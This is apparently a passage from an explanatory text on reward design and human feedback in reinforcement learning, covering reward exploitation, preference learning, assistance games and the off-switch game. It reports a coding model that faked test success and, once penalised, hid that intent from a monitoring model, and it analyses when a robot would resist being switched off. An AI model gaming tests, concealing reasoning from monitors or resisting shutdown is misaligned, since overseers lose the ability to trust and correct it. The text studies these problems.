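| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.69 | Circling |
| 0.9 | 2.43 | 1.91 | Finishing |
| 0.99 | 16.4 | 24.4 | Circling |

Every row uses the same reward function. With a discount factor of 0.8, the finishing line is too far away to count for much, while the first bonus is only four steps away. At 0.99, bonuses hundreds of steps ahead still add to the total. Finishing is the better plan only if the discount factor is between about 0.88 and 0.98. An engineer who tested her reward function at 0.9 would see the boat finish the race and could conclude that the function was sound. If a colleague then raised the factor to 0.99, perhaps to make the boat plan further ahead, the boat would collect bonuses instead of finishing.

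A bigger prize could outweigh the bonuses from circling, but the size needed depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, a prize of 30 is just enough. At 0.999, it would have to be about 255. As the factor approaches 1, the value of circling grows without limit, so no fixed prize is enough. It would be better to let the boat collect each bonus only once. The engineer could also replace the bonuses with potential-based shaping, whose extra rewards cancel out, so that circling gains nothing.

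Both repairs are easy for someone who has seen the boat going in circles. Before that, she would have to anticipate this loop and every other loop in the game. Not having to predict such loops is the clearest advantage of human involvement during training over a reward written beforehand, though a single look at the finished policy would also have revealed this one.

Language models exploit rewards in much the same way. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained on programming tasks and rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. Passing tests is about as precise as a reward gets, but the model learned to make the program quit early and report success, so that the tests never ran. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning,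 which stated what it was doing. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and trained the model heavily under that penalty, it kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down.

### Rewards that come too rarely

A correct reward can also be useless for learning. Suppose a household robot gets a reward of 1 when the table is completely clear and 0 otherwise. This reward leaves nothing out and can't be exploited, but a robot that starts by moving its arm at random will almost never clear the table. Nearly every attempt earns 0, so the robot can't tell promising attempts from hopeless ones.

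Engineers usually respond by making the reward *dense*, which means adding small rewards for reaching towards a plate, gripping it and lifting it. In their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise against this because they think a reward should specify what the agent is to achieve and leave the agent to work out how. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that one of the book's own examples does not follow this advice. It also reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

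Adding small rewards for intermediate steps can fix a sparse reward, but it can easily produce a reward function that the agent exploits. If a robot receives a reward of 0.1 each time it grips a plate, it can keep collecting reward by repeatedly gripping and releasing the plate.

Booth and colleagues used a small game called Hungry Thirsty to find out how much damage trial and error does. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

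The researchers first tried 5,196 such functions with a single learning algorithm and several settings. For each setting, they ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed over the whole of training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function kept its agents fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps in total at 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. This is a real experiment showing the same problem as the boat example, except that the scores cover the whole of training, so a function that described the task correctly could still rank low merely because agents learned slowly from it.

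### What experts do with four numbers

Booth and colleagues then gave the game to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. More than half (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of the food and water, the best policy under it did worse than the best policy under the true measure. Most of the reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were far apart.

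The other main finding is that 68% of the experts (15 of 22) *overfitted* their reward, meaning that they tuned it to their own algorithm or settings. The 22 exclude experts who had tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easy arrangements. The test for overfitting was also fairly easy to meet. An expert counted as having overfitted if any reward she had tried earlier beat her final choice by 20,000 fed steps on any one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 training episodes, that is an average gap of four steps per 200-step episode. Some gaps were far larger, and one participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031 with it.

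The 53% is more troubling because it concerns what the reward meant, not how well it suited an algorithm. The experts' remarks as they worked explain much of it. Most of them (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. One expert gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, as the best situation, −1 to being hungry and thirsty, as the worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, since the agent had at least drunk something. These ratings are reasonable, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Only 30% of the participants said anything to suggest they were thinking about how rewards add up over time.

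The game had a correct reward that was simple and easy to find: 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, and for two of them it was the best reward the researchers tested. Yet 97% of the participants added hints they didn't need. The experts' failure to get four numbers right shows that people often design rewards badly even when the task allows a good one, but it doesn't show that good rewards are impossible. A household robot is harder in a different way, since nobody has a formula for a well-kept home that an engineer could fall back on.

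Self-driving cars have the same problem with higher stakes. Booth and colleagues report that Knox and others reviewed published work on reinforcement learning for driving and found that every publication described designing its reward by trial and error. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, adapted from Knox and MacGlashan, of how such a reward can go wrong. A safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. This ranks the outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one drive in ten still has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. Under this reward, driving remains better than parking until the chance of a crash reaches one in six.

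To move that point to one crash in a thousand drives, the engineer would have to set the penalty for a crash at 9,990. Few people would arrive at that figure by judging how bad a crash feels compared with a pleasant journey, which is roughly the method that failed in Hungry Thirsty.

### The defence of written rewards

The most ambitious defence of reward design is the thesis of Silver and colleagues that "reward is enough", to which Taylor was replying. The thesis concerns what an agent could learn from a suitable reward, so it is compatible with the critics' doubt that engineers can write one. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Leike and others that, in principle, any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function. Booth's participants also had a suitable reward available, but more than half submitted a wrong one.

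A more practical defence is that ordinary people may be better at specifying rewards than experts' mistakes suggest. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to direct an agent in simple tasks, sometimes by stating a goal (the facts that should hold at the end) and sometimes by assigning rewards. Participants also predicted behaviour from a given goal or reward. The researchers expected goals to be easier. Participants overwhelmingly preferred goals, but were about equally good at specifying and interpreting both.

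This result is only partly encouraging for rewards, because being as good with rewards as with goals can still mean being poor at both. The task was also easier than it sounds. Success meant producing one particular sequence of actions in a world with no randomness, whereas Booth's experts needed a reward that worked for twelve arrangements of the grid. The paper's definition of a correct reward is also lenient. It requires only that the desired behaviour be among the best available, so a reward of zero for everything is correct, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The researchers label such rewards *underspecified*, a term that also fits the reward that left out the kitchen, and study them separately.

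Another defence is to keep written rewards but check them before training. Muslimani and colleagues propose a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person with knowledge of the task ranks some examples of behaviour, and the reward function, together with its discount factor, produces its own ranking from their returns. The score compares the two rankings pair by pair:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

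P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal. In the driving example, there are four options (safe driving, parking, crashing, and the car that crashes one time in ten), which make six pairs. Most people would rather stay parked than take a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so the rankings disagree on that pair and agree on the other five. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, so the engineer can tell that something is wrong before any car has moved.

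In a test, 11 practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and chose the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 examples. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw the score and a chart. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so the experiment showed that the score helps people use a consistent ranking. It didn't test what happens when the ranking comes from people who hesitate or contradict themselves.

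In a follow-up closer to real practice, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. This time one of the researchers had judged the examples by eye. Agents trained on the final rewards of the six people who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who did not.

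The difference is large, but the groups are tiny. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 points, which is possible with five people only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four hardly ever did. If one more person had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled. The score also didn't save much effort. People who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

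The coefficient is still a serious alternative to human involvement during learning. It uses people's judgements, but these can all be collected before the agent starts, so nobody has to watch the robot. However, people can rank only the behaviour they are shown. If no example includes a boat going in circles, a reward that favours circling can get a perfect score. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing examples that differ widely. In Hungry Thirsty, which takes place on a sixteen-square grid, they found that scores based on 12 examples closely tracked scores based on 1,200, but many more things can go wrong in a house.

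### Rewards written by language models

If people are bad at writing reward functions, one alternative is to have language models write them as computer code, as several research groups now do. The model proposes several rewards based on a description of the task, the researchers train a policy on each, and the model uses the results to revise the most successful reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods on equal terms. According to the paper, these methods typically produce rewards that far surpass those people write.

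The researchers compared six published methods on simulated robots and found most of them surprisingly similar. They also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. They combined a few simple choices into two methods of their own, which came first and second over 21 tasks. ERA-S uses the benchmark's score to pick the best reward in each round, and it beat the strongest earlier method that does the same. ERA-U has no access to that score and relies on a model that processes images of the robot. On the four tasks used for tuning, its success rate was 0.21 higher than that of the earlier method it was based on. The ranking held when the researchers left out the tasks used in development.

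Two of the researchers then watched the robots move. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, and the pair judged all nine unnatural. Robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed about instead. To find out whether the training was to blame, the researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock on the spot, and these earned about as much. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's reward, which people had designed. A language model that searches for high scores on a flawed measure will find them faster than a person would, so better automatic design could make the problem worse.

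Another simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

These findings come from only two raters, both authors of the paper, and a wider group might have had other expectations. The two agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). However, they differed little on how naturally the humanoids moved, giving the lowest possible mark in 70 of their 73 ratings. It is also unclear how much an odd gait matters, since a warehouse owner, for example, might not care how a robot walks as long as it arrives.

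The scratching robot is stronger evidence of a fault, because nobody wants a crushed arm, but its fault is also easier to fix in advance. Safety standards already limit contact force, and the robot scored poorly on a second reward in the same benchmark, which was meant to reflect human preferences. An engineer who remembers to include force can prevent the injury with a formula, but she has no formula for walking like a person, so that has to be left to someone's judgement.

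Judging from video also has limits. The raters' opinions on whether a robot had done its job matched the benchmark's scores closely for simple robot arms (0.78) but only weakly for the robots that assist patients (0.36) and the humanoids (0.26). The paper suggests the weaker matches arose because success in those tasks depends on things that are hard to see, such as speed and force. Reviewing the recordings did reveal that some camera angles hid the part of the scene that mattered, and that the model acting as judge had scored those clips anyway. But a person watching the scratching robot on screen would have seen an arm move to the right place and stay there, and would also have needed the force readings to protect the patient.

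## Learning the objective from people's judgements

Anyone could see what was wrong with the humanoids that earned high rewards while flailing about, but nobody had a formula that would have ruled the flailing out. Most arguments for involving people in training start from cases like this. People often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify, so engineers should let the agent learn its objective from people's judgements instead of writing the objective themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It isn't clear how to construct a reward for this task from the robot's sensor readings, but most people can tell whether an egg has been scrambled well.

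For learning from judgements to produce a value-aligned agent, judging behaviour must be easier than specifying the objective. An algorithm must also be able to work out what people want from their judgements, and those judgements must come from the right people.

### When judging is easier, and when it isn't

In the best-known example supporting this approach, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. A written reward would have to combine height, rotation, timing and landing angle, and nobody could demonstrate the movement because nobody has a body like Hopper's. But a person who watches two short clips can usually say which looks more like a backflip, and about 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to teach the robot. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and they believed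 the reward would be hard to write but did not test this.

The premise fails for the arcade game Qbert. The game's score already specifies the objective, but when people compared clips of one or two seconds, the agent never learned to beat the first level. When a program compared clips by their scores instead, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as one trained directly on the score. Comparisons could therefore carry enough information, but people apparently couldn't judge from the clips what the program could calculate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing. They made only one run with human judges, so another fault in that run could also be to blame.

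Some quantities can't be seen on video. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. A formula can include this with one term, but a person watching a video can't see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty. The robot that pressed on its patient's arm had the same kind of fault, which viewers couldn't see.

Judging behaviour is easier than specifying an objective when people can see quality in a few seconds of video but have no formula for it. Judging is harder when what matters can be measured with an instrument but not seen, or when an action is good only because of its much later effects.

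Demonstrations require skill, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that people often don't behave as they would want a machine to behave. For example, a man who leaves his own cups in the sink may still want a robot to wash them.

### From a choice to a reward

Preference learning turns such judgements into a reward in five steps.

1. The agent acts, and the system cuts short segments from the recording.
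2. A person watches two segments and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The system discards the pairs she can't compare.
3. The system adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the choices collected so far.
4. The agent trains with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's predictions as its reward.
5. The agent's new behaviour supplies new segments, and the person compares those.

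The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The reward model gives a number to every step of a segment. Call the sum of these numbers R₁ for the first segment and R₂ for the second. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, then gives

probability that she prefers the first = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

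Suppose the model predicts totals of 3 and 2. Exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the model gives a 73% chance that she prefers the first segment. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted her choice. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If she picks the first segment, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she picks the second, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

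Training changes the model in whichever direction reduces the loss. The total for the segment she chose rises and the other falls, each in proportion to the probability the model had given to the wrong answer. With a step size of 0.5, one update has these effects:

| She picks | Loss | New totals | New chance for the first segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31 | 3.13 and 1.87 | 78% |
| Second | 1.31 | 2.63 and 2.37 | 57% |

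The unexpected answer moves the totals almost three times as far. In practice the reward model is a neural network, and the update changes its weights rather than changing the two totals directly. This also changes its predictions for similar segments, so a model trained on a few hundred answers can score millions of steps that nobody watches.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Without the cap, one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair could change the model a lot.

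In the food-and-water game Hungry Thirsty, many experts overlooked how rewards add up. Preference learning avoids this mistake because the algorithm looks for rewards whose sums over each clip match people's choices. But each clip lasts only a second or two. A person who compares a clip of the agent drinking with one of it walking, hungry and thirsty, towards the food will probably choose the drinking, and the trained agent could again end up standing at the water. Longer clips would show more of the consequences, but Christiano and colleagues found that although they were more helpful per clip, they were less helpful per frame.

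### What the 2017 experiments found

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences, but only in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Their agents never saw the true reward, though the researchers used it afterwards to measure performance. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair.

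For the robots, 700 human comparisons were typically only slightly less effective than 700 from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 of the program's comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they slightly outperformed them. Results were more mixed for the games, although each game used 5,500 human comparisons. Agents learned something in most games, but in Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on the program's comparisons never matched those trained on the true reward.

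Sometimes people did better than the program. In the driving game Enduro, an untrained agent moving at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed one trained on the score with a similar algorithm. For a simulated robot called Ant, the contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped the robot more than a hand-written bonus for standing upright.

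As the instruction about Ant shows, the contractors in these fifteen tests were passing on an objective that someone had already put into words or into a game's scoring rule. The results show that comparisons can convey an objective to an agent with little human effort, but not that the contractors had values of their own about Ant or that the agent would have learned them.

The researchers also trained behaviours that had no score. Besides the backflip, they taught a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons, and the Enduro car to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300. These cases are more relevant to the alignment argument because the judges wanted the behaviour themselves, while the game's own score rewarded something else. The evidence of success is weaker because, without a score for these behaviours, it consists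 of videos and the researchers' own descriptions.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human labour for one Atari game cost only about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

### Why the timing matters

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to find out what each contributed. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The number of comparisons stayed the same (700 for each robot task and 5,500 for most of the games), but performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots.

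Early in training, an agent moves more or less at random. In a ball game, comparisons of this random play can teach a reward model that missing the ball is bad, but they contain few examples of skilled attacking play, so the model's reward estimates for such play are unreliable. As the agent improves, it spends more time in situations where the estimates are unreliable, and it learns whatever behaviour they favour. Collecting new comparisons during training provides human judgements about those situations.

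A program gave all the answers in this test and always chose the one that matched the true score, so human carelessness can't explain the failure. The answers were correct, but they were about the wrong behaviour. This is some of the most direct evidence for keeping people involved while the agent learns, rather than consulting them once beforehand. The paper concludes that feedback generally needs to be intertwined with learning.

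That is probably too general, because the experiment compared questions spread over training with questions about an agent that had only just started. If the agent is already competent when people judge it, a single batch of judgements may cover most of its later behaviour. A chatbot can write fluent sentences before anyone compares its answers, which may partly explain why collecting preferences offline has worked as well as it has. New judgements matter more as training takes the agent further from the behaviour people judged.

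How often people are asked may matter less. Christiano and colleagues asked many questions early in training and fewer later, so that when training had run twice as long, people were answering about half as many per step. They also used several reward models and favored pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. In some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

### Scoring the agent directly

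Before comparisons became the standard method, researchers had people score an agent's actions as it worked. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes one version, called TAMER. A person watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad. The agent learns to predict the score she would give each possible action, and takes the one with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up future scores, because Knox and Stone assume she already considers an action's consequences when she scores it. If a robot moves a glass out of the way before clearing the plates, she can praise it at once, although the benefit comes later.

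This makes learning very fast. Knox and Stone report in *TAMER* that their agents for *Tetris*, where the player fits falling blocks into complete lines, cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game. The best agents that learned alone needed about ten times as long. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to agents that work from images.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing green squares. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, others saw an alright dog that took a detour around it, and others saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.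 On a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), people who had seen the bad dog gave the dog's first step in that round an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

People were therefore scoring the step relative to what they had come to expect from this dog. An algorithm that assumes each score is a fixed measure of the action will misinterpret them. If a trainer gradually stops praising something the agent now does reliably, a TAMER agent can lower its estimate of the action and unlearn it. If the algorithm adds up scores like ordinary rewards, the agent may learn to repeat a loop that earns praise indefinitely, as the boat did with its bonuses.

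MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that reads a score as an *advantage*:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the agent now does in that state

Suppose a robot can clear the table by dragging the tablecloth, carrying plates one at a time or using a tray, and these methods are worth 2, 6 and 10 respectively. When the robot nearly always drags the cloth, carrying plates has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 and deserves praise. Once it nearly always uses the tray, carrying plates has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4. A consistent trainer can therefore give the same action opposite scores. COACH uses each score directly to make the action more or less likely, without a reward model. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviours to a real wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent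 Human Feedback* (2019) later combined it with deep neural networks.

Comparisons may suffer less from shifting standards, because the person sees both options and doesn't have to remember what the dog used to do, though none of these papers tested this directly. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also argued that methods like COACH, which learn only while a trainer is giving feedback, are impractical for tasks that need thousands of hours of experience. A button may still be better for teaching a robot one household habit in an afternoon.

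### An agent that is unsure of its objective

In preference learning, the agent maximises whatever the reward model currently predicts, and a separate part of the system decides what to ask people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different arrangement, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows them down by watching what she does. It is meant to serve her desires without adopting them. If she reaches for coffee every morning, for example, it should learn to bring her coffee.

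In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, knowing nothing about θ beforehand, would conclude only that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

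In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person does better by teaching the robot than by doing the job perfectly, and the robot does better by learning from her. Nobody has to specify the teaching or the learning in advance. Finding the best pair of strategies takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally.

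The argument's best-known application is to switching a robot off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows whether the plan is good or bad and always chooses correctly, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she stops the plan when it is bad. A robot whose only objective is to maximize her reward therefore does best by leaving her able to switch it off.

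If she makes the wrong choice some fraction e of the time, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than 2 only if e is below 40%. This threshold equals the chance that the plan is bad because the stakes are equal on both sides, so the robot defers when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot were 95% sure that its plan was good, it would let her decide only if she made mistakes less than 5% of the time.

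In the paper's own model, human mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, but the trade-off is the same. A robot that is certain of the person's preferences gains nothing by deferring to her, even if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The robot also has no reason to defer if it treats being switched off as a random event, because the event then carries no information about its plan.

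Some of these failures are desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let her switch it off. But the calculation uses the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A robot that is very confident in a faulty objective will not defer to its owner either, even though she may be the only one who knows that something is wrong. The protection also weakens as the robot learns, because each answer she gives makes it less uncertain and gives it less reason to consult her.

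Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. The result about the off switch doesn't apply to it, however, because their agent maximises the average prediction of several reward models. Disagreement between those models helps to choose which clips to show people, but gives the agent no reason to wait for an answer before acting. Engineers who want an agent that consults people because it is unsure would have to make its decisions depend on its uncertainty.

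### Different rewards behind the same judgements

Whatever method engineers use, more than one objective may fit everything that people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that every reward function can fit a person's behaviour when nobody knows how rational she is. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a reward function and a *planner*, which is the person's way of turning what she wants into what she does. If she eats biscuits all evening, she may like biscuits and plan well, hate them and do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing in particular and eat out of habit. Because a planner can be chosen to suit any reward function, watching her in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right.

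Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific practice of preferring the simplest theory that fits can't identify what people want from their behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an account that fits equally well and is about as simple as the correct one, and an account in which people want nothing is simpler still. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and this assumption can't be learned from any amount of behaviour.

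Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour also applies to judgements, because giving a judgement is a behaviour. Suppose someone valued the two segments with totals of 3 and 2 at −3 and −2 instead, and tended to pick whichever she liked less. She would also choose the first 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that people more often choose what they value more. That assumption is very safe for most comparisons, and people routinely make it about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Their theorem rules out learning values from data alone, but not from data combined with a sensible theory of how people choose. The practical difficulty is using that theory to tell when a choice was a mistake caused by an ordinary lapse or bias.

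With an assumption of this kind, much less ambiguity remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much each kind of data leaves. If people compare segments of every length, make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and answer an unlimited number of questions, their choices determine the reward for everything that can happen in that environment. If they compare only whole runs from the start, the reward can still vary, but only in ways that don't affect the best policy, such as potential-based shaping.

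A person's mistakes can help a robot learn how much she values different results. If she never erred, her choices would reveal only the order of her preferences. Suppose she always prefers a spotless kitchen to a tidy one and a tidy one to a flooded one, and the robot must choose between a method that reliably leaves the kitchen tidy and one that leaves it spotless half the time and flooded otherwise. The robot should choose the first method if the three results are worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, but the second if they are worth 10, 1 and 0. Her order is the same in both cases, so the robot can't choose correctly from the order alone. If she sometimes errs, and errs more often when two results are close in value, the robot can use the frequency of her errors to estimate how far apart they are.

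That depends on her errors having exactly the right pattern, and Skalse and colleagues stress how heavily their result relies on this assumption. The result also requires far more answers than anyone will give. Many reward functions will fit a few hundred comparisons, and which one is learned depends on how the network generalises.

Moving the robot to a new place brings back some of the ambiguity. Even perfect comparisons give no information about events that were impossible during training, so a robot that learned in a flat has no evidence about what its owner thinks of its behaviour on stairs. The problem is worse for demonstrations. If the reward can depend on where an action leads, and actions have even slightly different effects in the new environment, a reward that fits the demonstrations can take any value for those actions there.

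### Whose judgements count?

The assistance game has one person with one fixed reward, but most training projects collect judgements from many people and fit a single reward model to all of them. Suppose 60% of owners want the robot to tidy the bedroom while they are out, and 40% want it to keep out. A model fitted to everyone's answers will give tidying a total reward about 0.41 higher than keeping out, because that gap predicts a 60% majority. The model would learn the same gap from a single person who slightly preferred tidying and sometimes changed her mind, although nobody in the example has a slight preference. An agent that maximises this reward will tidy every bedroom, including those of the 40%, who may mind very much.

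Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, examined how much people disagree. They showed 21 people a small simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and asked whether one of the agents was behaving respectfully. Participants first discussed a few examples with a language model, which guessed at their reasons and suggested others they might consider. They then each labelled the same 50 further examples.

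The participants' agreement was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Together they mentioned twelve considerations, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, took other agents' apples or picked up rubbish. Only one pair of participants relied on the same set.

The researchers then trained simple neural networks to predict the labels. Networks trained on one person's 30 labels scored 59% at predicting that person's labels, where guessing scores 50%. A network trained on everyone's labels had 21 times as much data but scored only 48%, because people's answers conflicted. A reward model that used each person's conversation scored 68%, compared with 59% for a similar model without the discussion of reasons.

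Disagreement was less of a problem in the second study, in which nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid killing someone. Their agreement was 0.46. A network trained on everyone's answers scored 77%, about the same as personal networks, which scored 79%. When the networks worked from pictures, the shared network scored 77% and the personal ones 67%. The models that used conversations scored only 65% here. One reward model for everyone can therefore be a reasonable choice where people mostly agree, particularly if each person can give only a few answers.

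These are small studies of students and other young adults at one university, and Blair and colleagues never trained an agent with the reward models. We can't infer from them how much the owners of household robots would disagree. They are more informative about how people form their judgements. Several participants changed their idea of respect during the exercise, some because of the language model's suggestions. These changes may have been progress, since people think better about a question when someone raises a point they had missed. But they don't fit the assumption that there is a fixed reward that only the person knows and the machine has to discover, and they mean that whoever designs the questions has some influence over the answers.

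Blair and colleagues suggest first building a model of each person, then either personalising the agent or combining the models by an explicit rule. Personalising works well for cupboards and bedrooms, where the owner bears the consequences. When other people bear them, personalising can be wrong even if the model predicts the owner's judgements perfectly. A car could learn exactly which pedestrians its owner would spare, and the pedestrians could still reasonably object. The farm has a milder form of the same problem, since respect is owed to the neighbours and the study asked only the people training the agent. A pooled reward model also weights people's judgements, according to who happened to answer and how many questions they answered, but an explicit rule at least shows how much weight each group gets.

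## Keeping an agent safe while it learns

Human involvement would help keep a learning agent safe even if reward design worked perfectly. An agent that learns purely from consequences has to cause a harm, or something very like it, before it can learn to avoid it. Suppose a robot is learning to carry soup, and its reward of −1,000 for scalding its owner accurately reflects her views. The robot still receives that reward only after it has spilled the soup. A person in the room can see the bowl tipping and stop the arm.

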